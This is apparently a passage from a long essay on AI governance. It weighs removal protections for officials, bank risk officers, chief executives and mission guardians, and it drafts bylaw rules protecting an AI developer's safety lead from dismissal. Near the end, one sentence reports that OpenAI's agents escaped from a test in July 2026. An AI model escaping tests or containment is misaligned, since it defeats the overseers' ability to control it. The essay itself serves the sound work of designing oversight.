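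Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, Government Executive (2025) reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, reinstatement required irreparable harm, and Reyes found that losing the chance to serve out a 30-day notice period did not qualify. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress the notice letters and removed them again a month later.

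LH and the inspectors general all showed that their dismissals were unlawful, but only LH's dismissal was void. A duty to give reasons for a dismissal works if the person who has to give them fears how Congress or voters will react. If a company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, a chief executive who has to explain a safety lead's dismissal to them has more to fear than a president with a loyal majority in Congress.

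### Public officials and for-cause protection

Inspectors general never had for-cause protection, but many other American officials did. The 1914 law that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This limit resembles the narrow definitions of cause in executives' contracts, except that it protected the commissioner's job rather than a payment. The Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress gave similar protection to the leaders of dozens of other agencies.

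On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The majority held that FTC commissioners exercise executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. Otherwise, the majority argued, officials would not be accountable to the president, and the president would not be accountable to the public for what they do.

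The leaders of dozens of other agencies have probably lost their protection too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court left some questions open, including whether the president can directly remove lower officials whom an agency head appointed. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow, because the administration lost for firing a governor without first letting her argue her case.

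The decision rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't affect the rules for fund and swap compliance chiefs or a company's own bylaws. The argument about accountability does apply to companies, because a chief executive who has to answer for a model's release can reasonably complain about being unable to choose the person who approves it. But the chief executive answers to a board, and the board can itself take responsibility for the safety lead, as a fund's directors do for the compliance officer.

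### Do banks with stronger risk functions lose less?

The best-known evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), which covers 72 large American bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1995 to 2010. It uses a yearly index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. The index includes whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five highest paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its members had experience in finance.

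During the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that had scored higher on the index beforehand had a smaller share of bad loans, better profits and share returns, and lower tail risk, which is the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period studied, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and make safer loans, so the risk officer might have little to do with the result. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between banks. It doesn't remove the effect of changes within a bank, such as the arrival of a more cautious chief executive who promotes the risk officer and also cuts back on risky lending.

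The study's index also does not measure protection from removal. A chief risk officer could have high pay and a seat among the top executives but no protection from dismissal. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a risk function's standing is linked to smaller losses, but weak evidence that requiring a board vote on dismissal would reduce losses.

Another study of the crisis, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Reporting directly to the board is closer to what Article 76 and Rule 38a-1 require, but the study has the same weakness, because the banks chose their own reporting lines.

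### Two risk managers who lost their jobs

Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, in 2002. He told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. In November 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him and gave the top risk job to a manager from the sales side. Moore sued under Britain's whistleblower law, and HBOS settled on terms that stopped him from speaking publicly.

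HBOS asked KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate. KPMG concluded that Moore had not lost his job for raising concerns, and the bank's regulator accepted this. HBOS came close to collapse in 2008 and needed a takeover and public money. When Moore described his dismissal to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, Crosby, by then the regulator's deputy chairman, resigned from that post. He said that Moore's allegations had no merit.

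In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of British MPs and peers, called the risk function "a cardinal area of weakness" at HBOS. It found that successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field, had less standing than the heads of the lending divisions and knew their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank. The commission considered this an important reason why nobody at the top properly checked the bank's riskiest lending.

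This supports Moore's general complaint about how little influence risk staff had, but it doesn't settle why Crosby dismissed him. Moore's warnings centred on pressure to sell to ordinary customers, while most of the losses that ruined HBOS came from its corporate lending, its foreign business and its own investments. He might not have prevented those losses even if he had stayed.

A rule like Article 76 might not have saved Moore's job either. It protects the head of the whole risk function, and Moore ran only one part of it. The rule would also have put his dismissal to a vote of the directors, who had KPMG's report and did not bring him back.

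In late 2010 Michael Roseman, the chief risk officer of the American brokerage MF Global, warned its board that the firm could run short of cash if its large holdings of European government bonds lost value. He had the access to directors that Moore's supporters wanted for risk managers, but the directors still raised the limit on those holdings, as the chief executive, Jon Corzine, wanted. The firm replaced Roseman in early 2011 and went bankrupt that October. Republican staff on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded in 2012 that Corzine's decisions had caused the collapse.

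### What is different at an AI developer

Financial regulators can act when a risk or compliance officer fails at the job. In Britain, they must approve a large bank's chief risk officer and can ban an unfit person from the role. The SEC warned that its staff would examine a fund more closely if it hired a compliance officer who had hidden failures at another fund. No outside body licenses AI safety leads or asks a developer why its last one left. If a developer made its safety lead very hard to dismiss and that person proved incompetent, nobody outside the company could step in. Congress could create a licensing body, but after *Slaughter* it probably couldn't protect that body's leaders from dismissal by the president.

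A compliance chief or data protection officer can usually cite a law when objecting, but a safety lead must rely mostly on the developer's own policy, which the developer can rewrite. Experts have not agreed on how many tests are enough before a release, or how much a model may help an amateur biologist before the risk is unacceptable. This makes a just-cause rule hard to apply, because the limit in *Leistritz* depends on the qualities the job requires, and nobody has defined these for a safety lead.

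Safety leads also get less feedback. If a bank's head of risk allows bad loans, the losses usually show within a few years. When a safety lead delays a model, nobody may ever learn whether the model would have done harm. Directors therefore have little to judge the safety lead by except their reasoning, which the directors may not have the expertise to assess.

An AI developer's board that wanted an independent opinion before dismissing its safety lead might struggle to find someone both qualified and neutral. Few people are qualified, and many of them work for a rival developer, used to work for the one in question or, like outside evaluators, depend on it for access to models.

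Because of the shortage, an experienced AI safety researcher who is dismissed can probably find another job quickly, whereas Moore said he struggled to find work in banking after losing his job. That makes dismissal less frightening and objecting easier. It can also make resigning more tempting than a long argument, and a safety lead who leaves for a competitor can no longer delay the release.

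## Do removal protections protect safety judgement or entrench management?

Whether removal protections protect safety judgement or entrench management depends mostly on who could otherwise remove the protected person. Protecting a chief executive from removal by the board weakens the board's oversight, and several studies of listed companies suggest that this harms shareholders. Oversight may be stronger when a safety lead is protected from removal by the chief executive, but there is no direct evidence of this.

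### What studies of chief executives found

Fortune 500 companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives in an average year, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). To find out whether that was too few, Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, modelled a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and weighs the benefit of a replacement against the cost (*Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, 2010). He found that the model produces as few dismissals as real boards do only if the average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

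Suppose directors think replacing their chief executive would add $150 million to the company's value and cost $50 million in severance, search and disruption. Shareholders would gain a net $100 million from the dismissal. But a board that acts as if dismissal would cost $200 million will keep the executive.

Taylor attributes most of the $200 million to entrenchment, meaning reluctance to dismiss that doesn't reflect a real cost to shareholders. His model predicts that shareholder value would rise 3% if boards stopped behaving as if dismissal were so costly. But he inferred the entrenchment from how rarely boards act, and directors may have good reasons for patience that the model leaves out. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the reluctance comes from contracts and bylaws and how much from friendship or a dislike of confrontation.

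Changing leaders can be costly even for a board with no loyalty to its chief executive, because it may still struggle to find someone better suited. In *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, Nickerson (2013) estimates that the cost of switching chief executives lowers the median company's value by 4.8%, and he connects much of this to poor matches between companies and the people who run them.

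In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009) built an "entrenchment index" from six of 24 written governance provisions at American companies. They found that companies with higher scores had lower valuations and worse share returns between 1990 and 2003, and described the differences as economically significant.

None of the six provisions in the Entrenchment Index limits the dismissal of an officer. Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015) explains that four of them, including staggered boards, stop a majority of shareholders from getting its way. The other two concern takeovers. Poison pills make a hostile bid very expensive, and golden parachutes pay executives who lose their jobs after one. Golden parachutes are a kind of severance, but most of the index measures how well directors can resist shareholders,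 which protects a chief executive only if the directors want that person to stay.

The results also don't prove that the provisions reduced value, because a company with a weak share price may adopt defences out of fear of a takeover. *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) presents newer evidence against the view that protecting incumbents lowers a company's value. Several hundred studies had used the index by then, but that is little reassurance if the index is a poor guide.

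Contracts may even make executives less short-sighted. *CEO Contractual Protection and Managerial Short-Termism* (Chen, Cheng, Lo and Wang, 2015) found that companies whose chief executives had employment or severance agreements were less likely to cut research spending to avoid reporting a fall in earnings. An executive who will receive severance has less to fear from one bad year. Delaying a model for safety is similar to spending on research because the company gives up earnings now for a later benefit. But a company keeps much of the benefit of its research, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to other people.

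These studies concern companies' value or spending, and none measures harm to the public. A chief executive who gave up profits to hold back a dangerous model would look worse in data on shareholder value than one who released it, until something went wrong. The studies also cover chief executives at established companies, so they provide very little evidence about safety leads.

### The case for protecting a cautious leader

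The argument for protecting a chief executive from removal starts from the premise that safety sometimes requires an AI developer to give up money. Investors may punish a leader who does this, because they bear the cost and the public gets most of the benefit. A leader whom investors can't remove is freer to be careful, so a founder who cares about the mission should have that protection.

Caution can be expensive. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, cites an estimate from the data company PitchBook that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic also owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal figures in thezvi's review of the prospectus. It cannot cancel most of those contracts, so it would still have to pay if it paused training.

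But caution is sometimes profitable. Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract in early 2026 after refusing to let the military use its models without limits. Its valuation then rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Fast-growing revenue probably explains most of the rise, but the refusal did not ruin the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers reward refusals they can see, but they never hear about a decision not to train a model, so they cannot reward it. If so, the case for removal protections is strongest for decisions that outsiders are least able to check.

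Investors sometimes ask for more caution, so the claim that they punish it is also too simple. Shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. The company pushed back, and Mark Zuckerberg's control of the votes protected management from these investors. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times.

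A defender of protection could answer that Meta's investors had a financial reason to care about the harm, since the company could end up paying for it. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is worth, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they have less reason than the public to prevent one. The argument for protection is therefore stronger for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones.

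The last premise is that a protected leader will be careful. Anthropic's prospectus calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may reduce the value of the shares. Yet in February 2026, when its founders ran the company without stock market investors to satisfy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

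*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the valuation was higher each time the policy was weakened, so investors may also have influenced the changes. But Kaplan's reason was competition, and a removal protection does not restrain competitors. If one developer gives up a profitable project, another can take it over. A protected leader can still campaign for rules that bind every developer, and can accept some burdens without waiting for competitors to do the same. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

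### When the protected leader changes

A voting rule that keeps investors from replacing a careful founder also keeps them from replacing a reckless one. A careful founder may become less careful, perhaps because of competition or because years of successful releases make the risks seem smaller. The founder may also leave and pass the protection to someone with other priorities.

One safeguard is to end the protection when the founders leave, as Anthropic's charter does. This deals with successors, but not with a founder who changes his mind and stays. Another is to share the power among several people. Dario Amodei can't direct the founders' votes by himself, whereas Elon Musk can block his own removal at SpaceX. Sharing power helps if Anthropic's seven founders judge Amodei independently, but they have stayed together for more than five years and might all change their minds for the same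 reason.

A company could also make the protection expire after a fixed period unless independent directors renew it, but it might then expire just as the technology becomes most dangerous. The designers of Anthropic's trust, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, wanted the trustees to become harder to overrule over time because they expected the need for commitment to grow. That reasoning will convince people who trust the protected leaders, but anyone who worries that those leaders will change will want protection that weakens over time.

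### Fried and Reiter's argument about mission guardians

A company can give removal protection to a separate group that looks after its mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" if they can override investors and choose their own successors. Critics usually complain that guardians do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, and at worst cause "double trouble", where they harm investors and achieve the opposite of their mission.

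The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The directors and Unilever settled their conflicts in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

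Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The directors probably didn't cause all of this decline. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022, when investors disliked its attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

The directors' own protection eventually failed. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to add a nine-year limit on directors' service. The limit included years already served, so the chair and two other directors had to leave. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. In early 2026 they asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

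Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI, whose directors put investors' money at risk by dismissing Sam Altman in 2023, apparently in part over safety. After he returned, safety-minded researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the dismissal may well have made OpenAI less safe.

Two failures are a small sample, and OpenAI's is open to dispute. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, concerns about product safety did not cause Altman's dismissal. If so, his return did not overturn a safety decision, though it left the company with fewer people inclined to make one. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives, but think the result was harmful either way.

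Another reply is that the directors failed because they prepared badly. They relied on a memo they had not checked and did not foresee how employees would react. Directors who answered to investors could have made the same mistakes. Fried and Reiter doubt that such directors would have dismissed Altman, and they are probably right. But those directors might also have kept him if he had been a danger to the public, which is the situation guardians are meant to handle.

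The same events can support the opposite criticism. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted from its mission by 2023, because Microsoft and the staff could bring Altman back. The two accounts are compatible, since guardians who overreach and lose can be replaced by people who do too little. Fried and Reiter themselves expect OpenAI's current directors to be tempted to put profit first.

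Insulation from investors does not always lead to a crisis. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter see little risk of a severe conflict at either company, because the trust and the foundation depend on its profits to fund their work. An AI developer can't rely on the same incentive, because its guardians are meant to refuse some profitable projects.

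Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's 2023 rule, which let a supermajority of investors overrule the trust. They call this power a kill switch. They expect guardians to avoid unreasonable decisions for fear that investors will use it, and investors not to use it when humanity really is at risk. But investors would have to recognise the danger even when they stood to lose a great deal of money by acting on it. Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. OpenAI's outside shareholders have only a weak version. Two-thirds of them can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the nonprofit can immediately appoint replacements.

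The paper predates the prospectus, which thezvi reads as giving this power to the founders and employees. Investors might overrule the trustees to protect the share price, while founders and employees might do so to protect the chief executive.

### Whom does the protection work against?

Every removal protection takes power away from someone. This probably strengthens oversight if the protected person checks those who lose power, but probably weakens it if they check the protected person.

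| Who has the protection | Who loses the power to remove them | Likely effect on oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | The board | Weaker |
| Chief executive | Investors | Weaker, unless an independent board can still act |
| Trustees or guardians | Management | Stronger |
| Trustees or guardians | Investors | Depends on who judges the risk better |
| Safety lead | Chief executive | Stronger, if the board is independent |
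| Safety lead | The board | Weaker |

SpaceX's rule weakens oversight because it stops the directors from dismissing Musk. OpenAI's rule helps the board judge Altman by excluding employees from the vote on him, but it also lets a minority of the outside directors keep him in office.

A safety lead should therefore have strong protection against removal by the chief executive and much weaker protection against removal by the independent directors. If the lead were strongly protected from the directors too, they would be in the position of the Ben & Jerry's directors, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals". Four hard cases show how this arrangement can still fail.

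Suppose a safety lead refuses to approve a model because of a badly designed test, and the chief executive correctly thinks the model is safe. Protecting her job is harmful if the only way to release the model is to dismiss her. It does much less harm if the independent directors can approve the release themselves and leave her in place. The opposite mistake, approving models too easily, is harder to catch because it causes no disputes, so the directors may not notice it until a model does harm.

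A safety lead may be a close ally of the chief executive and approve whatever he wants. She doesn't need protection from him, because he has no wish to dismiss her. The board may want to dismiss her, though, and a rule that protects every "good-faith safety judgement" could make that harder, because it would cover her approvals as well as her refusals. The rule should protect only decisions to refuse, delay or warn.

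The board may side with the chief executive. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI presumably chose its current directors partly because it expected them to behave differently from those who dismissed Altman. Directors like these may simply approve a safety lead's dismissal when the chief executive asks for it. Requiring a board vote could then make things slightly worse, because the company could describe the dismissal as an independent decision. In that case, only someone outside the board can protect the safety lead.

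Finally, the company may keep the safety lead and ignore her, while telling the public that she is very hard to fire. Her job is worth protecting only if management needs her approval or has to take the decision to the directors when she doesn't give it.

### A model provision for a safety lead

This draft assumes that the company's safety policy requires the safety lead's approval before each release. "Independent directors" are directors who don't work for the company and have no close personal or financial ties to its chief executive.

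1. The independent directors appoint the safety lead for three years and may renew the appointment once. Only a majority of all the independent directors, voting at a meeting, can remove her.
2. They must give her written reasons at least five working days before the meeting. She may answer them in person, with a lawyer.
3. A good-faith decision to refuse or delay approval, or a good-faith warning about a model's risks, is not a ground for removal. Serious incompetence is a ground if a qualified outside reviewer confirms it.
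4. On the day she receives the reasons, the company must send a copy to a named outside body.
5. If she disputes her removal, an arbitrator decides within 14 days whether the directors broke these rules, and can reinstate her. She stays in post until then.
6. While she is in post, the company can release a model without her approval only if a majority of the independent directors vote to do so and record their reasons.
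7. Taking away her power of approval, or a material part of her staff or computing, counts as removal.

Each protection prevents one failure and risks another.

| Element | What it prevents | What it can cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote of independent directors | The chief executive fires her for blocking a release | Part-time directors take too long to notice that she is bad at the job |
| Written reasons | The company invents a reason after firing her | Lawyers write reasons too vague to be useful |
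| Exclusion of good-faith judgements | She loses her job over an unwelcome decision | She presents poor work as a matter of judgement |
| Notice to an outside body | A friendly board removes her quietly | A false accusation spreads and damages her career |
| Fixed term | An unsuitable lead stays indefinitely | She becomes more agreeable as renewal approaches |
| Quick review | She wins her case long after the release | An arbitrator with too little time reaches the wrong decision |

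The exclusion of good-faith judgements is the hardest part to write. Without it, the directors could dismiss a safety lead for a single refusal and call it a loss of confidence. But her work consists largely of judgements, so a broad exclusion could protect her however bad they were. The outside reviewer can address this by examining her methods over many decisions. The reviewer could find her incompetent if she repeatedly misread test results, even if she meant well, but not if she and the directors merely disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

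Directors who find a protected safety lead too cautious may have to keep her until her term ends. This is tolerable because they can release a model without her approval. They don't have to prove she is incompetent to overrule her, but they have to take responsibility for the release. Directors who overrule her every time would leave her with little influence, though their recorded reasons would show what they had done.

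The choice of outside body matters because that body may be the only check on a board that sides with the chief executive. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could receive the notice, since it can halt a release. At Anthropic, the trust would be the natural choice. It already receives regular briefings under the company's scaling policy and can demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It can also replace most of the directors, so they would have reason to take its questions seriously. A developer with no such body could notify a state attorney general, who may not have the staff or expertise to respond.

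Sending an outside body the reasons for a removal could expose trade secrets or details of a dangerous capability. The company could withhold technical details that the outside body doesn't need, but it should not be able to withhold the accusation itself. The safety lead should also be able to send her reply, so that the outside body hears both sides.

A three-year term is a compromise, since a longer one would give a safety lead more security but risk keeping someone whose skills were out of date. If her term could not be renewed, she would have no reason to please the directors to keep her job, but the company would lose her experience sooner. She might also start thinking about her next employer, which could be a competitor or a customer. The company should not be able to shorten a term once it has begun, as the new owner of Ben & Jerry's did with its directors' terms.

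The deadlines are short because a refusal can cost the company far more than the safety lead's salary or severance. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $890 million a week, according to Legal 500. If a three-week delay cost a company of that size a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $270 million, roughly 85 times the $3.15 million severance in the earlier example. The protection therefore has to come from keeping her in post and holding the model back.

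Suppose a safety lead refuses to approve a model on a Friday, and the directors give her written reasons for removal the following Monday. They can meet a week later. If they vote to remove her and she disputes it that day, the arbitrator has another two weeks to decide, so she stays in post for about three weeks in all. The directors can vote to release the model as soon as they meet. Her refusal may delay a safe model by a few days, but it also gives her a chance to explain any danger to people who can stop the release.

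The company could get around the removal protections by appointing an obliging safety lead in the first place, so the draft gives the appointment to the independent directors. The chief executive would still need to work with her, and might stop consulting her if he had no say in the choice. The directors could let him suggest candidates and object to theirs, but should not let him veto an appointment.

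He could also avoid asking for her approval by using a model only inside the company. A model can cause harm there too, for example by escaping from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The draft should therefore define "release" to include internal use once a model reaches a capability level set in the safety policy. Only the independent directors should be able to raise that level.

The rules should go in both the bylaws, which bind the board, and her contract, which she can enforce herself. The bylaws should also require a majority of the independent directors to approve any amendment to these rules, or the full board could repeal them with the votes of the chief executive and other employee directors. Delaware law leaves officers' terms largely to the bylaws and the board, so a company could probably adopt most of the draft if it made her an officer. It is less certain that directors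 can promise never to dismiss an officer over a good-faith refusal, since they might later believe keeping her would harm the company.
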